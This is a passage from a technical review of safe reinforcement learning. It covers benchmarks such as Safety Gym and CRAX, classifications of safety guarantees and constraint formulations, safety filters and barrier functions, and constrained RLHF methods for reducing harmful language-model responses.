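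Once everyone uses the same formulation, these are natural things to sort by. But the catalogue spreads Lagrangian methods across all four sources of data, and it puts algorithms that reformulate the problem into a class called "Other Formulation". It has no class for teachers who intervene or for worst-case criteria.

### CRAX

In June 2026, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, moved both the simulation and the learning onto graphics processors. At its peak, CRAX runs 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that it would have taken nearly a year on the older benchmark. They tested PPO and seven safe methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty:

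| Method | How it handles cost | Highest return within the limit (of 24) | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the limit is broken | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Constrained policy updates, related to CPO | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising return and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned price | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | Learned price with damping | 1 | 79% |
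| PPO-Cost | Subtracts cost from reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining safety budget | 1 | 25% |

No method is best everywhere. PPO-Lagrangian is the most reliable at meeting the limit but often earns little reward. CRAX does not include CPO, so it cannot settle the disagreement about that method. Learning from camera images remains largely unsolved. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images, with or without a limit.

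On the easiest version of the goal task, FOCOPS had the highest return of the safe methods, 37.2, but its average cost of 25.1 was just over the limit. The win went to PPO-Lagrangian, with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, though Ray and colleagues had allowed for violations "within noise of zero". PPO ignores cost, and its two wins came on tasks where it happened to stay under the limit.

The strictness of the cost limit of 25 also depends on episode length. In Safety Gym, the limit allowed one unit of cost per 40 steps. CRAX uses the same limit for episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps, which allows one unit per 8 steps in the shortest task and one per 80 in the longest.

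CRAX runs fast enough to test how reliable such rankings are. The average margin of error was about 40 per cent of the score with three runs per method and 22 per cent with five. Tomilin and colleagues used ten for their main results. Settings unrelated to safety also affected the rankings. On the box-pushing task, reducing how much PPO may change its policy in one update raised the returns of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, moving them ahead of FOCOPS.

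The benchmark's original purpose was to measure safety during training, but this has become less prominent. The main results in both Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX concern final policies. Tomilin and colleagues report cost during training separately, but they count only cost above the limit, the approach Ray and colleagues argued against. On the humanoid speed task, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O all exceeded the limit during training but met it at the end. P3O, which learned fastest on average, also had the most violations on seven of the eight tasks.

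### Methods outside the format

The common standard let researchers check their results against one another's. Without it, they might have mistaken the contradiction over CPO for a difference between two definitions of safety. But the standard does not measure every kind of safety. Its environments include no teacher for an agent to ask for help, and a rover does not score higher for making sure it can always return home. Methods like these can still be useful, but they do not appear in the rankings.

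*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods in Robotics* (2025) shows how this can affect a survey's conclusions. It covers methods based on control theory, formal verification and constrained optimisation, judges their performance by results on OmniSafe, and favours constrained optimisation. Since OmniSafe is a library built around constrained optimisation, its results are weak evidence against the other two families. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) had already built a separate benchmark, *safe-control-gym*, to compare such approaches more fairly. It gives methods from control engineering access to the equations of motion and lets researchers add repeatable disturbances.

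Constrained methods also differ in ways that the average cost doesn't show. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread of costs for a wheeled robot during training. The Lagrangian method with damping had a lower mean cost than CPO, 13.72 against 16.75, but in its worst one per cent of episodes the cost was at least 83, against 73 for CPO. The paper's own method, designed to meet the limit in almost every episode, had a mean cost of 0.22 and no cost in at least 99 per cent of episodes, with only a slightly lower return.

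In CRAX, a version of the same method met the limit in only a quarter of the tests. Tomilin and colleagues found it very sensitive to one discount setting. At one value it failed to meet the limit, and at another it met it but earned almost no reward on two of three tasks. The contrast may therefore reflect tuning more than the method.

The benchmark papers acknowledge most of these limits. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by practical robotics problems but not exact simulations of them, and warn that safety filters can be sensitive to how a benchmark scales a robot's actions. Ji and colleagues say that Safety-Gymnasium does not cover every form of constraint, particularly those that arise when people and machines work together, and that its results may not transfer to real applications.

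Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only limits on expected total cost and left out agents that learn a model of their environment. Ray and colleagues had singled out such agents as especially promising, because an agent without a model or a memory of past experience has to keep having accidents to learn from them. This line of benchmarks also still lacks the wider suite that Amodei and colleagues wanted, with abstract catastrophes as well as physical ones. Nearly all the dangers in the existing benchmarks are places a robot should not enter, things it should not touch, or speeds and postures it should avoid.

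## Sorting methods by the strength of their guarantee

Safety Gym's cost limit applies only to an average, whereas control engineers often want proof that a machine will never leave its safe range. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) built their classification in *Safe Learning in Robotics* around this difference, sorting methods by how strong a guarantee each one gives and how much the designer must know about the system beforehand.

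### Three safety levels

Brunke and colleagues write each constraint as a function $c$ of the state $x_k$, the action $u_k$ and a random disturbance $w_k$ at step $k$. The function is positive when the robot is unsafe. For a helicopter that must stay below a 10-metre ceiling, $c$ could be its height minus 10. Level III, the strongest, is a hard guarantee:

$$c(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le 0 \quad \text{for every step } k$$

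Level II is a chance constraint at each step:

$$\Pr\big(c(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le 0\big)\ge p \quad \text{for every step } k$$

Level I only encourages safety. The designer can allow violations of size $\epsilon$ and add a penalty for them to the objective, or limit the expected total:

$$c(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le \epsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c(x_k,u_k,w_k)\Big]\le d$$

The constrained criterion limits the expected total, so the Lagrangian methods and the other constrained algorithms in Safety Gym's rankings belong to the lowest level.

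In Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues published in 2021, the agent trains a safety critic, a function that estimates how likely each action is to lead to a failure. A learned recovery policy takes over when an action looks too risky. Brunke and colleagues put such methods at Level I because the critic learns from experience alone, with no model to check its estimates against.

At Level II, the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) requires an initial policy known to be safe in a small region and a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity whose fall at every step proves that the system will settle at its target. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error for each prediction, learns the unknown part of the system's behaviour. The agent uses these margins to work out a region from which its policy will very probably bring the system back to the target. It explores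 the states in that region where the margins are widest, which narrows them and lets the region grow.

Tube-based model predictive control reaches Level III. The controller plans several steps ahead with an approximate model, carries out the first action and then plans again. The designer calculates beforehand how far the real machine can deviate from the plan. If gusts and model errors can push the helicopter at most half a metre off its path, the controller plans for a ceiling of 9.5 metres and the real helicopter stays below 10. Overestimating the gusts makes the controller more conservative than necessary, so later versions use flight data to narrow the margin.

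A higher level does not always mean a stronger guarantee, because the probability in Level II applies to each step separately. A helicopter that makes fifty decisions a second takes 3,000 steps in a minute. With $p = 0.999$ and independent violations, its chance of flying for a minute without a violation is about 5 per cent. If the agent meets a Level I limit of 0.001 on the expected number of crashes per flight, the chance of a crash in the whole flight is at most 0.1 per cent. Methods for such limits belong at Level I mainly because they rarely come with a proof that the agent will meet them.

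Brunke and colleagues also count stability as a safety constraint, although none of the formulas above expresses it. Level III therefore includes methods that prove a quadrotor will settle into a hover but do not prove that it will stay below the ceiling on the way.

The scheme has gained more acceptance than most. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls the division into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees "the common classification". But it lists Recovery RL under probabilistic guarantees, along with a method by Dalal and colleagues (2018) that corrects actions using learned approximations of the constraints, whereas Brunke and colleagues put both at Level I. They probably disagree over whether a learned estimate of danger counts as a probabilistic guarantee or only as a helpful guess, and the formulas do not settle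 that.

### What the designer must know

Brunke and colleagues split the system's behaviour into a part that the designer knows beforehand and a part that the agent must learn from data. This gives three families of methods:

| Family | What the designer supplies | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Learning uncertain dynamics | An approximate model and assumptions about its errors | II or III |
| Encouraging safety in reinforcement learning | Usually no model, sometimes not even the constraints | I |
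| Certifying a learned controller | A model, and often a backup controller | II or III |

Methods with stronger guarantees mostly require more prior knowledge. The scheme contains no methods that give a hard guarantee without any prior knowledge, and none should be expected, because Krasowski and colleagues say that hard guarantees require a model of the parts of the system that matter for safety.

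Brunke and colleagues ran one method from each family in simulation. They gave a quadrotor's predictive controller a model with 1.5 times the true mass. The controller broke its position limit with this model alone, but stayed within it after a Gaussian process learned a correction from 80 seconds of flight data. On a cart that balances a pole, Dalal and colleagues' method trained on more than nine hours of simulated experience. It still had some violations, but far fewer than ordinary PPO. In a third test, a component that corrected PPO's actions kept the cart within limits that PPO alone broke. Brunke and colleagues present these runs as illustrations, not a ranking. The gap between 80 seconds and nine hours is partly due to the different tasks.

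### One steering command, three treatments

A component that corrects another controller's actions is a *safety filter*, or shield. In the version that Brunke and colleagues describe, the filter changes the action as little as possible while keeping the next state in a safe set:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\; \|u - u_{\text{learn}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} \in \Omega_{\text{safe}} \;\text{ for every possible disturbance}$$

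The set $\Omega_{\text{safe}}$ contains only states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set indefinitely. It contains no supercritical states, to use the term Hans and colleagues applied to gas turbines.

Krasowski and colleagues subdivide the hard-guarantee class by what happens to an unsafe action. Their literature search returned 620 papers, of which 47 gave hard guarantees during both training and deployment. The methods in these 47 papers all need a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if a check has shown that action $a$ is safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The function may equal 0 for a safe action, but it must never equal 1 for an unsafe one.

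Suppose a car can steer between 30 degrees left (−30) and 30 degrees right (+30), and a wall is close on its right. The check has verified every angle from −18 to +6, but the agent selects +20.

*Action replacement* swaps the command for a verified one. The substitute can be a random angle between −18 and +6, or come from a failsafe controller that always steers back towards the middle of the road. The failsafe version needs only one safe action, so it is the practical choice when there is no time to work out the whole safe range.

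*Action projection* picks the verified action closest to the one the agent wanted:

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{\hat a}\; \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1$$

The car steers at +6. This stays as close as possible to the agent's intended action but leaves the car near the wall, where fewer angles may be safe at the next step.

*Action masking* stops the agent from choosing an unsafe action. If the car has three settings, −15, 0 and +15, and +15 is unsafe, the mask removes it and rescales the other probabilities. An agent that would have chosen the three with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 now chooses −15 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6.

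Masking is harder with a continuous range of angles. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing method, so they proposed one that squeezes the full range into the safe one:

$$\tilde a = (a-a_{\min})\,\frac{a^{\varphi}_{\max}-a^{\varphi}_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}} + a^{\varphi}_{\min}$$

Here $a^{\varphi}_{\min}$ and $a^{\varphi}_{\max}$ are the ends of the safe range. The two ranges must have the same centre, so the car can use only the verified angles from −6 to +6. A command of +20 becomes +4. But a command of −18, which was already safe, becomes −3.6, so the car loses much of its ability to steer away from the wall.

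The treatments also change what the agent learns. Projection makes it try actions at the edge of the safe range far more often than other actions, whereas random replacement spreads the extra trials evenly.

### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three classes on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learners (TD3, SAC, DQN, PPO with continuous actions, and PPO with discrete actions) and ran each with ten random seeds. All three classes used the same set of safe states, so differences in performance could not come from one filter having a better model.

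They also varied what the agent learned from after a correction: the action it had proposed, that action with a penalty for being unsafe, the action the filter carried out, or both the penalised and the corrected actions.

All the filtered agents stayed safe, while the unfiltered ones still had violations after training converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward of the three classes and intervened less often than projection. Replacement and projection both performed best with the penalty, earning higher rewards than the average unfiltered agent. Learning from the corrected action helped projection but hurt replacement, perhaps because replacement moves the action further from anything the agent would have chosen.

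On this evidence, Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacing unsafe actions with a failsafe action and penalising the agent for proposing them. This method is simple to build and was among the best performers. They recommend masking when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. They advise against projection unless the designer already has suitable equations for it, because small numerical errors can leave the optimisation problem with no solution.

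The comparison is unusually well controlled, but the recommendations are based on two small tasks. The result for masking also partly reflects the new squeezing formula, which did well on the pendulum and had mixed results on the quadrotor. Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on harder problems before drawing firmer conclusions.

### Where a barrier enters

Many safety filters use a *barrier function* $h$, which is zero or negative in the safe set and positive outside it. For a cart that must stay within one metre of the centre of its track, $h$ could be $p^2 - 1$, where $p$ is its position. The controller then has to satisfy a condition such as:

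$$h(x_{k+1}) \le (1-\eta)\,h(x_k)$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, the cart may use up at most half its remaining margin at each step. At 0.8 metres, $h$ is −0.36, so $h$ must be −0.18 or lower after the next step, which means the cart can't move past about 0.91 metres in that step. If the condition holds at every step, the cart never reaches the end of the track.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* sorts methods that use barrier functions by where the barrier enters. It can be a term in the reward or a penalty in the loss that trains the policy. Marvi and Kiumarsi (2021) did this for lane keeping, with a coefficient that trades safety against performance. The barrier can also act as a filter during execution, as in Cheng and colleagues (2019), who correct the learned action by the smallest amount that satisfies the barrier condition. Or it can constrain the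 policy optimisation itself, as in some methods that use chance constraints or two nested optimisation problems.

The same barrier function can support guarantees of different strengths. Used in the reward, it only discourages the cart from leaving the track, which is Level I. Used in a filter with a correct model, it can give a hard guarantee. But if no action satisfies the filter's condition, the system can freeze, so some designers add a slack variable that allows small violations. Brunke and colleagues define a constraint with a penalised allowance as Level I. An engineer who knows only that a method filters actions with a barrier function therefore can't tell which level it provides.

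### Zero safe episodes in the worst run

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) show how much the level of guarantee can matter in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. They tested eight methods on two tasks in which following the target exactly is unsafe. In one, a simulated vehicle follows a curve that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but it must stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre. In the other, a quadrotor follows a vertical loop that reaches 3.5 metres, but it must stay below a ceiling of 3 metres.

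They trained each method with ten random seeds and tested every trained policy on 1,000 episodes. An episode was safe only if every state in it was safe. The errors below are averages over the middle half of the ten runs, and the safety figures are for the worst run:

| Method | Type | Lane error (m) | Safe episodes, worst run | Loop error (m) | Safe episodes, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
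| SAC, low penalty | Penalty | 0.53 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| SAC, high penalty | Penalty | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.8% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Expected cost | 0.52 | 0% | 1.94 | 0% |
| CPO | Expected cost | 2.51 | 0% | 10.62 | 0% |
| CBF-RL | Barrier filter | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |
| MPS | Switching filter | 0.68 | 96.8% | 1.99 | 100% |
| PS2, hand-designed backup | Projection filter | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
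| PS2, learned backup | Projection filter | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |

PS2, Yun and colleagues' own method, simulates a backup policy from the current state and changes the agent's action just enough to keep a safe recovery available. On the lane task, SAC-Lagrangian tracked the curve as closely as PS2, but only 30 per cent of its episodes across all ten runs were safe, and in the worst run none were. SAC-Lagrangian achieved part of its accuracy by leaving the lane. A vehicle that followed the curve perfectly where it lay inside the lane, and drove along the lane's edge elsewhere, would have an error of roughly 0.35 metres.

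Both SAC-Lagrangian and CPO had a cost limit of zero. Since the cost could not be negative, an expected total cost of zero would have meant practically no violations. The formulation was therefore about as strict as a hard constraint, but the algorithms did not meet the limit. This is a good reason to classify guarantees separately from problem formulations.

However, the levels did not predict every result. SAC with a high penalty has no guarantee, yet all its episodes on the lane task were safe. MPS is a shield with a formal safety argument, but about 2 per cent of its episodes on that task were unsafe, apparently because it switched rapidly between the learned policy and the backup near the edge of the lane.

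The subclasses of replacement and projection were even less predictive. Krasowski and colleagues, who proposed them, had found replacement better than projection, and they classify MPS as replacement. Here the best method was a projection filter, but so was CBF-RL, the least accurate of the four methods that Yun and colleagues group as provably safe. The quality of the backup policy or barrier seems to matter more than how the filter handles an unsafe action. PS2's lane error was nearly twice as large with the hand-designed backup as with the learned one.

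When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from a trained PS2 quadrotor, it broke through the ceiling in every episode. The policy had not learned to be safe by itself, so the guarantee applies only to the policy and filter together. Adding the filter to an ordinary policy after training also made it safe, but training with the filter in place cut tracking errors by 41 to 45 per cent.

### Hard guarantees and their assumptions

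One objection to sorting by guarantee is that a proof is only as good as its model and assumptions, which the level doesn't show. Two helicopter filters could both be at Level III, one assuming that gusts stay below 5 metres a second and the other below 15. At a site with gusts of 8 metres a second, only the second filter's guarantee would be valid.

Krasowski and colleagues include some methods designed for unbounded disturbances, where a hard guarantee is generally impossible, because these methods would be provably safe if the disturbances were bounded. They also note that designers often weaken the safety requirement to "legal" safety, which excuses unavoidable accidents that others cause. Yun and colleagues group CBF-RL with the provably safe methods, although their quadrotor version doesn't formally construct a safe set and caps its corrections at the motors' limits. A capped correction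 may no longer satisfy the barrier condition.

The perfect scores in the 2026 experiment don't refute the objection either. PS2's proof assumes that the designer knows the system's equations and that the system has no random disturbances, and both assumptions were true in these simulations. The experiment therefore shows that the filter works when its model is right, but not what would happen on a real quadrotor with a low battery.

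All three works largely accept the point. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions in the formal problem. They list checking those assumptions as an open challenge because it is difficult before the robot operates. Yun and colleagues reply that a formal guarantee is generally impossible without prior knowledge of the system, and that their assumptions are therefore reasonable. They leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

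Krasowski and colleagues give the most practical answer, which is that the filter's model does not have to be accurate as long as the range of behaviour it allows includes everything the real system can do. Engineers can check this against recordings of the real machine and widen the range if the recordings fall outside it. They must also verify that the sensors measure the state within known error bounds. However, recordings cover only conditions the machine has already operated in, and a wider range makes the filter more restrictive.

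A better label would state the conditions under which the guarantee holds, for example "hard, for gusts below 15 metres a second". Brunke and colleagues' second dimension partly does this by recording how much the designer has to know, but it does not record whether the designer's beliefs are true.

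## Sorting problems by the form of their constraint

An engineer has to decide what a guarantee should cover before asking how strong it is. The requirement might be that a helicopter crashes on fewer than one flight in a thousand, that it spends less than a second per flight above its altitude limit on average, or that it never exceeds the limit. García and Fernández's taxonomy puts an agent built for any of these in the same class, "constrained". This did little harm in 2015, when their table had four entries in that class. Once constraints became the common standard, readers could no longer tell from the word which requirement an algorithm was meant to satisfy.

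### Totals and single steps

*Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021) divides constraints into cumulative and instantaneous ones. A cumulative constraint limits something that builds up over a run, such as a robot's energy use. The limit can apply to the expected discounted sum, the mean per step, or the probability that the total exceeds a threshold. An instantaneous constraint applies to each step separately, as when a car must not hit anything.

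Liu, Halev and Liu split instantaneous constraints again, into explicit and implicit ones. An agent can check an explicit constraint, such as a storage limit, with a formula before it acts, but it has to learn about an implicit one, such as a limit on network delay. This second split concerns the designer's knowledge more than the form of the constraint, since a limit on delay would become explicit if someone found a formula for the delay. It still matters in practice because, they report, an agent can usually avoid all violations of an explicit constraint, but for implicit ones the only method that did so relied on a human supervisor to block bad actions. They add that CPO handles only limits on discounted sums, while Lagrangian methods also work for limits on probabilities.

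*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) surveys only methods for *state-wise constraints*, which must hold at every step, as in a Level III guarantee. In one example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. Whether it may let go depends only on the current state, and releasing the glass safely at other times does not make up for breaking it once.

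Zhao and colleagues sort the methods by whether the constraint holds throughout training or only after it, and then by whether they use a safety filter. Methods that are safe only after training can explore dangerous states, which helps them earn more reward, but they usually have no proof of safety. Zhao and colleagues also describe a study by He and colleagues of agents that keep violating constraints even when the limit on total cost is zero. The researchers blamed the cost function and searched automatically for a better one. Agents trained with the new cost function had no violations after training.

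### Two policies with the same average

An invented example shows how much the form of the constraint matters. Policy P has one violation in every episode. Policy Q has 20 violations in 5 per cent of episodes and none in the rest. If each violation has an undiscounted cost of 1, both policies have an average cost of 1 per episode.

| Constraint | P | Q | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of at most 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
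| At most a 10% chance of any violation | 100% | 5% | Q |
| Average cost of at most 5 in the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 | P |
| No violation at any step | Violated | Violated | Neither |

The second constraint is a chance constraint, which limits how often bad episodes occur, and the third is a limit on CVaR, which depends on how bad they are. This difference is why they lead to opposite conclusions about P and Q. Q is the better policy if a single violation can kill someone, but P is better if each violation is a second of overheating and the motor survives one second but not twenty. The conclusions also depend on the parameters. If CVaR is computed over the worst 20 per cent of episodes instead of the worst 5, Q's CVaR drops to 5 and Q becomes acceptable.

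### Seven formulations

Wachi and colleagues classified problems by the mathematical form of the constraint and listed seven common forms. In the table below, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, between 0 and 1, $H$ is the last step, and $\Phi$ is the set of error states. $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The limit is $d$, or $d_t$ if it varies by step. The last two columns give the number of entries in their catalogue that learn by interacting with an environment, and how many of those have a proof of safety during training.

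| Formulation | Constraint | Entries | Proof for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{\,t} c_t\big] \le d$ | 17 | 1 |
| Expected time in error states | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t \in \Phi)\big] \le d$ | 4 | 1 |
| Joint chance constraint | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t \in \Phi \text{ for some } t\big] \le d$ | 4 | 4 |
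| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t] \le d_t$ for every $t$ | 3 | 2 |
| Total cost in every run | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{\,t} c_t \le d\big] = 1$ | 2 | 0 |
| Cost at every step, fixed limit | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[c_t \le d] = 1$ for every $t$ | 8 | 7 |
| Cost at every step, changing limit | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[c_t \le d_t] = 1$ for every $t$ | 2 | 2 |

For a helicopter, the joint chance constraint could require that at most one flight in a thousand ever goes above the ceiling. A limit on the total in every run suits a battery, since no flight may use more than the battery's charge. The last two formulations are state-wise constraints, one with a fixed limit, such as a single ceiling for the whole flight, and the other with a changing limit, such as a ceiling that drops halfway through.

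These classes seem useful because the form of the constraint is a good guide to whether a method was designed to be safe while it learns, although the definitions don't mention training. Only one of the 17 entries for expected total cost has a proof of safety during training, compared with nine of the ten for state-wise constraints. This is partly because such proofs, like other hard guarantees, usually assume prior knowledge of the system.

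The list is not exhaustive. Besides the return-home rule, Wachi and colleagues exclude limits on the variance of the return and rules written in formal logic or ordinary language from their framework. The list also omits CVaR.

### Turning one problem into another

Wachi and colleagues also worked out how the seven problems are related. They say one problem *can be transformed* into another if, for any constraint of the first kind, some constraint of the second kind allows exactly the same policies. A *conservative approximation* allows only policies that the original constraint allows, but it may rule out some good ones.

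Expected time in error states equals expected total cost if each step in an error state costs 1 and every other step costs 0. A limit that is the same at every step is a special case of one that can change from step to step.

The link from the joint chance constraint to expected time in error states needs a short proof. It starts from Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities:

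$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t \in \Phi \text{ for some } t\big] \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{H} \mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t \in \Phi\big]$$

The sum can be larger because it counts a run once for every step spent in an error state. Next, a quantity that is always 0 or 1 has an average equal to its probability of being 1, so each probability on the right can be replaced by an expectation. Finally, a sum of averages is the average of the sum:

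$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t \in \Phi\big] \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{H} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathbf{1}(s_t \in \Phi)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \mathbf{1}(s_t \in \Phi)\Big]$$

If the expected number of steps in error states is at most $d$, the chance of ever entering one is also at most $d$.

This lets a researcher solve a chance-constrained problem with an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm. If the researcher sets the cost of each error step to 1 and the limit to 0.001, any policy that meets the limit enters an error state on at most one flight in a thousand. Several libraries have algorithms for expected total cost, but few have algorithms for joint chance constraints.

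The costs must not be discounted, however. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the total, so a policy could meet the limit and still fail often.

The replacement can also be far too strict. Policy Q has a 5 per cent chance of any violation, well within a limit of 10 per cent. But its expected number of violations is 1, ten times the limit of 0.1 that the replacement would impose. One remedy is to count only the first violation in each episode, so that the expected count equals the chance of a violation, 0.05 for Q and 1 for P. The agent's state then has to record whether a violation has already happened. Liu, Halev and Liu describe a more general version of this idea by Xu and Mannor (2011), which handles limits on the probability that a total exceeds a threshold. That problem is NP-hard, and the method works only for small problems.

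A limit on CVaR can also be written with an ordinary average. If $Z$ is the total cost of an episode and $\alpha$ is the worst fraction of episodes, then:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

For policy Q with $\alpha = 0.05$, setting $\nu$ to 0 gives 20 × 0.05 × 20 = 20, as in the table. An algorithm can adjust $\nu$ along with the policy during training.

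For a limit on the total cost in every run, Wachi and colleagues use the idea of a remaining budget $\eta_t$:

$$\eta_0 = d, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

Costs are never negative, so once the total exceeds $d$, it cannot come back down. A limit on the total is therefore equivalent to a changing limit on each step, whose cost must not exceed the remaining budget. Suppose a helicopter may fly above its ceiling for three seconds per flight. After two seconds above the ceiling it has one left, and after three it must stay below for the rest of the flight. The Sauté algorithm, which shows the agent its remaining budget, relies on this conversion.

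Wachi and colleagues apply the same algebra to expected total cost and conclude that a limit on it can be transformed into a limit on expected cost at each step. However, the limits in their proof are expected remaining budgets, which depend on the policy. No limits fixed in advance would be equivalent to the limit on the total. Suppose a run has two steps and the expected total may be at most 1. A policy may incur an expected cost of 1 at the first step or at the second. Any fixed limits that permit both policies also permit an expected cost of 1 at both steps, for a total of 2.

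When the limit applies to every run, an agent can track how much of it remains and treat that amount as part of the state. For a limit on the expected total, it has to estimate the policy's average total cost across all runs. Liu, Halev and Liu describe a method of this kind by Satija and colleagues (2020), who trained an estimate of the cost accumulated so far and used it to set a constraint for each step.

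From these links, Wachi and colleagues conclude that the two most general formulations are expected cost at each step and cost at every step with a changing limit. They consider algorithms for these two promising because single steps are easier to handle than totals. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, call state-wise constraints among the most challenging in the field. The two views are compatible, since checking one step is easier than predicting a total, but making a neural network pass the check every time is harder. Converting other problems into the general formulations is of limited use for now, because the catalogue has only five online entries for both combined.

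### Average harm in language models

The difference between an average and a ban also matters when developers train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the separate model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains two scoring models, a reward model on crowdworkers' judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on their separate judgements of harmlessness. The cost $C(x,y)$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is positive if the response is harmful and negative if it is harmless.

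They first wrote the constraint they actually wanted, which was that no response to any prompt should be harmful:

$$C(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y$$

They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

where $d$ is a setting that makes the limit stricter or looser. They trained the model with a Lagrangian method. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, as judged by crowdworkers, and the model had also become more helpful. A fixed penalty for harm did worse at all seven weights they tried.

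This is a large improvement, but the average can hide harmful responses even more easily than in the case of P and Q. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets a limit of zero, although the second response is harmful. A robot with non-negative costs cannot offset a collision this way. The remaining-budget argument also fails here, because a very harmless response would refill the budget.

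Peng and colleagues replace each negative cost with zero before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\big] \le 0$$

The two responses now have costs of 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 breaks the limit. Since no term is negative, the average can be zero only if essentially every response is harmless, so this constraint is equivalent to the original ban. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model that already met the limit on average cost, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make the model safer, while training with the new constraint reduced the number of unsafe responses. In practice, the constraint still works as a penalty whose weight grows during training, and they concede that it may be impossible to find a model that fully satisfies the ban.

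Other successors to Safe RLHF change different parts of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the limit on average harm but adds a guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet it. The guarantee addresses errors in estimating the average, not rare harmful responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its response.

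Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, do target rare harmful responses. They sort the costs of a model's responses from lowest to highest and compare them, position by position, with those of a reference model. If $F(q)$ is the cost below which a fraction $q$ of responses falls, the constraint is:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(F_{\text{ref}}(q) - F_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

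The weights $w(q)$ determine how much each response counts in the constraint. Equal weights cover the whole range of responses, while putting all the weight on the most harmful 5 per cent produces a CVaR constraint.

They compared this method with Safe RLHF on a language model with three billion parameters. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst responses, the same kind of conflict as between Q and P. About 97 per cent of its responses were rated safe, against 93 per cent for Safe RLHF, though the judge was the cost model used in training. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, an independent judge found the CVaR version less harmful in 28.6 per cent of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9 per cent, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF.

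The formula adds up the positions where the new model is better than the reference and ignores those where it is worse. Suppose the reference always has a cost of 0, and a new model has a cost of −20 half the time and 30 otherwise. With equal weights the integral is 10, so the new model meets the limit of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, although its average cost has risen to 5. They acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the new model is nowhere worse than the reference, which they say is typically almost true by the end of training. In their experiments, every version had a lower average cost than the model they started from.

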